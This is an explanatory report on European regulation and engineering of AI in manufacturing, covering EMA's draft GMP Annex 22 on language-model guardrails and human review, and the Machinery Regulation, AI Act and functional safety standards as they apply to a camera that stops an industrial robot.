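EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to the event's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry association speakers as leaders of all six topics, although EMA also invited academics and other regulators. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, which was still pending when Drapeau wrote in mid-August. The event's web page includes the questions but not the experts' answers.

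EMA asked how far guardrails can reliably "prevent, detect, or contain" invented data and wrong recommendations. A guardrail is a control around an AI model that blocks, corrects or escalates unsuitable outputs. Suppose a language model summarises the record of each batch of tablets for the person who decides on release. An ordinary program could serve as a guardrail by comparing every number in the summary with the record and blocking the summary if any differ. This would reliably catch an invented test result. It would miss the omission of a serious deviation, unless the program also had a list of everything a summary must contain. A second language model could check for omissions, but it might miss the same ones as the first.

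The experiments on complacency suggest that reviewers may become less careful when guardrails leave them few errors to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. A reviewer working without guardrails catches 80% of them, so 4 remain. With guardrails that stop 18 of the 20, she sees an error in only about one summary in 500. If she still catches 80%, 0.4 remain on average. If she becomes less careful and catches only 30%, 1.4 remain. The guardrails still help, but they reduce the number of remaining errors by a factor of about three instead of ten. A company should test the guardrails and the reviewer together, because validating them separately would miss this effect.

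EMA also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and suggested validation data, stress tests and analyses of failures. A company could plant errors in summaries and count how many the guardrails stop. If they stop 270 of 300, they probably stop between 86% and 93% of all errors of that kind. The result would be weak evidence about kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the language model changes.

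The company might not know about the change. Drapeau points out that a supplier hosting a model can alter its parameters, standing instructions or safety controls on the supplier's own schedule. EMA asked how manufacturers can track such changes and audit cloud suppliers. It also asked whether the annex needs its own rules against tampering or whether Annex 11 already covers this. A manufacturer could require a fixed version and advance notice of updates in its contract, and retest with the planted errors before accepting an update. If a supplier refuses these terms, the manufacturer can't meet the draft's requirement for change control, whatever guardrails it adds.

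Drapeau doubts that technical controls are enough. Even if EMA lifted the exclusion, several clauses would be hard to apply to a language model. Nobody can prove that test documents were absent from training data they can't inspect. A model's explanation of its answer is also output, and may not describe how the model reached that answer. The probability it assigns to a word doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so it may fail to answer "undecided" when it should. He concludes that the last layer has to be a qualified person who is accountable for the decision.

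Drapeau is right that a company can't transfer accountability to a model. But accountability doesn't make a person good at finding errors, and he concedes that a reviewer may be unable to see how a plausible answer went wrong. His argument supports human review mainly where the reviewer can check the model's output against another source, such as the original batch record.

### Decisions that no safeguard might cover

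EMA asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. It also asked whether the effort could become so disproportionate that companies should not use generative AI for some tasks. Industry's request for a risk-based framework is compatible with such limits, but there are none in ISPE's comment on the scope or the notes of the February meeting. Regulators haven't committed to a position either.

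One way to decide how a language model may be used is to ask what could reveal its mistakes later. If a model summarises one batch badly, an auditor can compare the summary with the original record. If the model instead leaves a test out of a new medicine's specification, every later check will leave it out too, as in the batch release example. Another of EMA's questions specifically concerns cases like this, where defects are hard to detect and the impact on patients is high. For such decisions, qualified people should work out the requirements themselves, and a model could at most look for anything they had forgotten.

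Disproportionate effort is easier to recognise. If a reviewer has to read the entire record to check a summary for omissions, and that takes an hour with or without the summary, the model adds a source of error without saving any time. Guardrails make sense only if checking the output takes clearly less work than producing it manually, and for many GMP documents nobody has published measurements of either.

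### Where the text stands

In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of its data steering group on 16 June, give early 2027. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' group plans to send the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026, which fits with early 2027 if the Commission takes a few months to publish it. According to Pharmaceutical Online, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026.

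EMA must also make the annex consistent with the general machine learning guidance it is preparing. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, still under negotiation in June, would require the agency to develop AI guidance for manufacturing and other stages of a medicine's life. Until the annex is final, the existing Annex 11 and the rest of the GMP guide apply to AI systems in European plants. A company planning to use a frozen inspection model can reasonably prepare by measuring how well its human inspectors perform before it replaces them, because it won't be able to establish that baseline afterward.

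## AI in machine safety functions: European law and technical standards

Annex 22 is meant to protect people who take medicines. Europe has separate rules for the devices that protect the workers who make them, such as those that stop a robot arm before it hits someone. In most of the cases so far, AI ran or inspected a process while other layers caught its errors. A manufacturer could also use AI as the protection layer, for example in a camera system that stops the robot when it recognises a person.

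### A camera in place of a light curtain

The conventional device is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the entrance to the robot's cell. When something blocks a beam, the curtain stops the robot. It cannot distinguish a person from a falling box, so it stops the robot for either.

Engineers can list the ways a light curtain fails. If a transmitter burns out, its receiver gets no light and the robot stops, which is safe. A receiver stuck on "light" would be dangerous, so the curtain regularly switches off each transmitter for an instant and checks that the receiver's output changes. Two output switches monitor each other in case one sticks. A technician can test the whole device by moving a rod of a set thickness through the beams. Installers also know that a shiny surface can reflect a beam around someone's arm, and they can check for this.

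The camera's hardware can be tested in much the same way. The neural network is harder to test because it can miss a person even when nothing is broken. It might fail on someone who is crouching, wearing a coat the colour of the floor, or carrying a box that hides their head. Nobody can list every such case by studying the network, and no test rod can represent every person in every position.

The camera also has to be quick. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so the detection boundary has to be at least this far away:

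minimum distance = walking speed × total time to stop

Safety engineers commonly assume that a person approaches a machine at 1.6 metres a second. If the machine takes half a second to stop, a light curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the hazard, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams. A camera that takes 0.2 seconds longer than the curtain to respond needs another 0.32 metres. Missing one image in a stream of ten a second adds only 0.16 metres, but consecutive images look alike, so a network that misses someone once may well keep missing them.

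A camera has the advantage that it can let the robot keep running when a pallet passes. It can also detect someone already inside the cell, whereas the light curtain monitors only the entrance.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, cites a human-detecting vision system as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

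Under the regulation, a safety component can be software. A factory that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the rules still apply if it trains its camera system in-house.

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body. One is safety components that perform their safety function through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another is machines with such a system built in, though the notified body then has to examine only that system. The notified body can examine the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's whole quality system.

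The regulation's technical annex adds requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Safety software must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. If the camera failed to stop the robot, investigators could use the data to find out whether the camera had missed the person or recognised them too late.

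It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that the manufacturer froze before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the model evolved during training and the unpredictable results appear in operation. Intertek earns money from assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. The term's ordinary meaning favours a narrower reading, since a frozen detector's behaviour doesn't evolve after it reaches the factory.

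The purpose of the list supports Intertek's reading, however. The European Union lists a category if its products carry a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technology. A frozen neural network meets both requirements. Under the narrow reading, a robot maker could avoid outside assessment of a built-in camera by freezing its network, even though a frozen network is just as hard to verify as one that keeps learning. The dispute matters less for now for cameras sold separately, because devices that detect people are on a second list. Their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU has formally recognised as a way to meet a law. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that none yet existed for AI in machinery.

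### When factory AI is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, and AI in a factory can qualify in two ways. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment. AI can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes evaluating workers and assigning tasks based on their behaviour. A program that ranks operators by speed can therefore be high-risk even if the program that controls their reactor meets neither condition.

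The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the omnibus, postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machines. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for sensitive uses, such as evaluating workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for safety components of listed products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
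| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | None planned | By 2 August 2028 |

Before the omnibus, the maker of the robot camera would have had to meet the high-risk requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union has moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

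Critics see this change as a weakening. EDRi, a digital rights group, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that it pushes AI in machinery towards rules for one sector instead of the AI Act's general ones. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the framework. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation could apply without these additions for just over 18 months, from 20 January 2027 to 2 August 2028.

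The additions will also cover only AI that Article 6(1) classes as high-risk, which depends on whether the product needs third-party assessment. Whether a robot's built-in camera is subject to third-party assessment and the new requirements could therefore depend on how "self-evolving" is interpreted.

### Are process control and medicine inspection included?

The omnibus also clarified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the developer calls it. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control is excluded.

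The learning controller at the ENEOS Materials column shows how these rules could work in a European plant. It is meant to keep the column steady and save steam. If an independent interlock makes the column safe whatever the controller does, a controller failure should not endanger anyone, and the exclusion probably applies. That argument is much weaker if the interlock uses the controller's own level gauge.

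Under Article 6(1), a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a listed product that needs third-party assessment. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres are still on the list, so AI that acts as a pressure vessel's safety device could be high-risk. An ordinary controller that chooses set points will usually fall outside this category.

Medicines are not on the list, so AI that inspects tablets or predicts their quality is normally outside the high-risk rules, although its errors can hurt patients. GMP governs it instead, which makes the final wording of Annex 22 more important. The inspection machine must still be safe for the people who work beside it.

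### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
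- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so it allows a human on the loop. Since the omnibus, it no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission must reflect it in the new machinery requirements.

Human oversight is hard to apply to a robot stop, because nobody can check the camera's decision in the half second before the robot hits someone. The power to override a stop is also dangerous, because a supervisor who thinks it is a false alarm might restart the robot with a colleague still in the cell. Overseers should be free to stop the robot at any time, but should have to confirm that the cell is empty before they cancel a stop.

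*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes oversight of single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, in which people study the AI's results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. For the robot, a safety engineer could review every late stop each week, along with recordings made while people were in the cell. She might find that the camera reacts late to people who enter from a dark corner. Her review would not protect anyone who enters from that corner before the problem is fixed, so the factory would still need another layer of protection.

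Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An operator who had only half a second to press a stop button would be in that position.

### Why functional safety standards fit learned models badly

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the process industry's IEC 61511 derives from it. IEC 61508 deals with random hardware failures through failure rates and tests, and with design mistakes mainly by prescribing that engineers write down each requirement, trace it through the design to the code, review the code and test each part.

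This works well for a light curtain. "If a beam goes dark, switch off the output" takes a few lines of code that a reviewer can read. The camera's requirement is "stop if a person is in the cell", and no line of code defines a person. The network learned its definition from labelled images, which specify it incompletely. A reviewer could not tell from the network's millions of parameters whether it recognises someone who is crouching.

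Some standard test measures also mean little for neural networks. Engineers check ordinary software partly by making sure their tests run every line of code. A typical network performs the same multiplications on every image, so testing it on a single photograph can run nearly all of its code. That test would be complete by this measure but would provide almost no evidence of whether the camera detects people.

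The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. This does not rule out a camera that recognises people, but the standard gives no method for qualifying one. Japan's plant safety guidelines are stricter and bar learned components from safety functions at those levels.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

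ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to fill this gap. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI both by how far engineers can verify the technology and by what the AI does in the safety system.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes according to how far it can be verified. Existing safety standards are enough to verify AI in Class I, which might include a small decision tree that an engineer can read in full. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods for showing that it has them. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such properties and methods. A network that recognises people would be in Class II at best.

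The usage levels run from A to D. Here is how they might apply to the robot:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The camera alone decides when to stop the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | AI reports that the light curtain's lenses are getting dirty |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions | AI helps write or test the curtain's software |
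| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The camera slows the robot before anyone reaches the curtain |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | AI counts finished boxes on a separate network |

The same camera can be at level A1 or C depending on the design around it, so a company can reduce what it has to prove by changing that design. The report describes one such design, in which a conventional function supervises the AI. For example, the camera monitors several metres of floor and slows the robot as people approach, while a conventional laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object and stops the robot if anything comes too close. The camera can signal the robot to slow down, but it cannot raise the scanner's limit or cancel its stop. This resembles the backup controllers that researchers have tested for process plants, except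 that the fallback is to stop, which is usually safe for a robot.

A small change can undo the arrangement. Suppose the factory lets the camera switch off the light curtain when it detects a pallet, to avoid needless stops. If the camera classifies a person pushing a pallet as a pallet alone, it disables the one device that would have stopped the robot. The AI is then back at A1, even if the factory treats it as a convenience feature.

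ISO and the IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in mid-2025. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and following one gives manufacturers no legal presumption that they meet the Machinery Regulation unless the EU recognises that specification.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

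A manufacturer has to rely heavily on tests because examining the network reveals so little. The 3/n rule for tests without a failure, used for vial inspection, also applies here. Each time a person enters the cell counts as one trial, even if there are several hundred images of that entry.

| Entries with no miss | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) supported | Corresponding SIL limit |
|---|---|---|
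| 30 | Below 0.1 | SIL 1 |
| 300 | Below 0.01 | SIL 2 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.001 | SIL 3 |

An annex to IEC 61508 applies the same arithmetic to existing software, provided the test resembles actual use. Passing the test would not be enough for a SIL claim, since the standard also has requirements for hardware and for how engineers develop the system.

The condition about actual use is hard to meet. Suppose the camera misses 0.1% of people who are standing and 10% of people who are crouching. In the test, 1% of people crouch, so the average miss rate is about 0.2%, and the camera has a 55% chance of completing 300 entries without a miss. In the factory, 20% of people crouch because technicians kneel to clear jams. The real miss rate is therefore about 2.1%, roughly twice the SIL 2 limit, even if the camera appeared to meet that limit in the test.

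Probability of failure on demand (PFD) may also be the wrong measure. IEC 61508 uses it for functions that act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shut-off on a tank, but people may walk into a robot cell every hour. For frequent demands, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures, which at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 must be below one per million hours. With one entry an hour, the camera could miss no more than about one entry in a million. Demonstrating this would take 3 million entries without a miss, or 750 years for one robot running 4,000 hours a year.

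### Can simulation fill the gap?

A computer can generate 3 million scenes of people entering a robot cell in varied clothing and lighting, including situations too dangerous to act out, such as a person lying under the moving arm. Simulation is therefore very good at finding failures. Using it to show that failures are rare is harder, because a failure rate measured in simulation applies only to the simulated factory.

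Suppose the camera detects everyone in a million simulated entries, which supports a miss rate below 0.0003%. In the real factory, 0.5% of entries happen while steam from a cleaning machine is in the air, and the camera misses a fifth of those people. The real miss rate is therefore at least 0.1%, more than 300 times higher. Another million simulations without steam would not reveal these misses.

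Engineers could instead check how much of real conditions the simulator covers. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one real entry in 1,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, they would have to examine about 3,000 real entries and find no such case. They would also have to be able to recognise a missing feature. Simulation can reduce the number of real trials, but a claim of one miss in a million would still rest on an assumption about the simulator that nobody had tested to that level.

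A safer way to collect real data is to run the camera alongside a working light curtain, without letting it control anything. Each time a person breaks a beam, engineers learn whether the camera detected them. A hundred robots with one entry an hour would produce 400,000 trials a year. Collecting 3 million trials would still take seven and a half years, and changing to a new version of the network would weaken the evidence from the old one. The 3,000 trials needed for a more modest claim would take a few days, but trials collected only in summer would provide little evidence of how well the camera detects people in winter coats.

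### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure. The nine agencies are from the United States, Australia and five other countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

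The agencies' guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies' reasons include that the models are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. The best counterexample so far is Alhazmi's later simulation, in which a language model supervised a chemical plant for 39 runs without a trip. But supporting a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.01 takes about 300 runs, so 39 are too few for most safety claims. The plant's ordinary interlocks also stayed in place.

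CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They acknowledge that a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. This is good advice for slow processes, but a robot's stop function needs a fallback that works without a person.

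The fail-safe advice suits the robot better. The agencies advise operators to set performance thresholds below which the equipment returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. If the camera's image freezes, for example, the robot could slow down and rely on its laser scanner. They also prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network. A camera that stops a robot needs some connection, but it can be a single wire that carries only a stop signal.

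The agencies recommend continually updating models with new data to reduce errors, but this conflicts with safety assessment. If a notified body has assessed a camera, an update could require another assessment and would weaken the evidence from earlier trials. A factory would do better to collect data continually but release updates rarely, after testing each one.

### Adding AI to conventional protection

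None of this is a good reason to exclude AI detection from the cell, because a camera that could never justify a SIL claim by itself can still prevent injuries that the conventional devices would not.

Suppose a technician walks through the light curtain, which stops the robot, and kneels behind a machine. A colleague who thinks the cell is empty resets the curtain and restarts the robot. The curtain is working correctly, but it monitors only the entrance, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) in this scenario is 1. If this happens once a year, and a camera that can block the restart detects the technician nine times in ten, the expected number of dangerous restarts falls from 1 a year to 0.1. The company can get this benefit without claiming credit for the camera in its safety calculations.

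The camera's benefit depends on people checking the cell as they did before. If colleagues stop checking because they rely on the camera, they might attempt five dangerous restarts a year instead of one. The camera would let through an average of 0.5 a year, which is still fewer than the one a year without it. At more than ten attempts a year, the factory would be worse off than without the camera.

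False alarms can also cancel the camera's benefit. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. If the camera blocks every tenth restart for no reason, someone will soon look for a way to bypass it. The factory should therefore keep its rule that whoever restarts the robot walks round the cell first, and record each time the camera then detects someone. Those records would show how often the walk-round misses a person, which few factories are likely to know.
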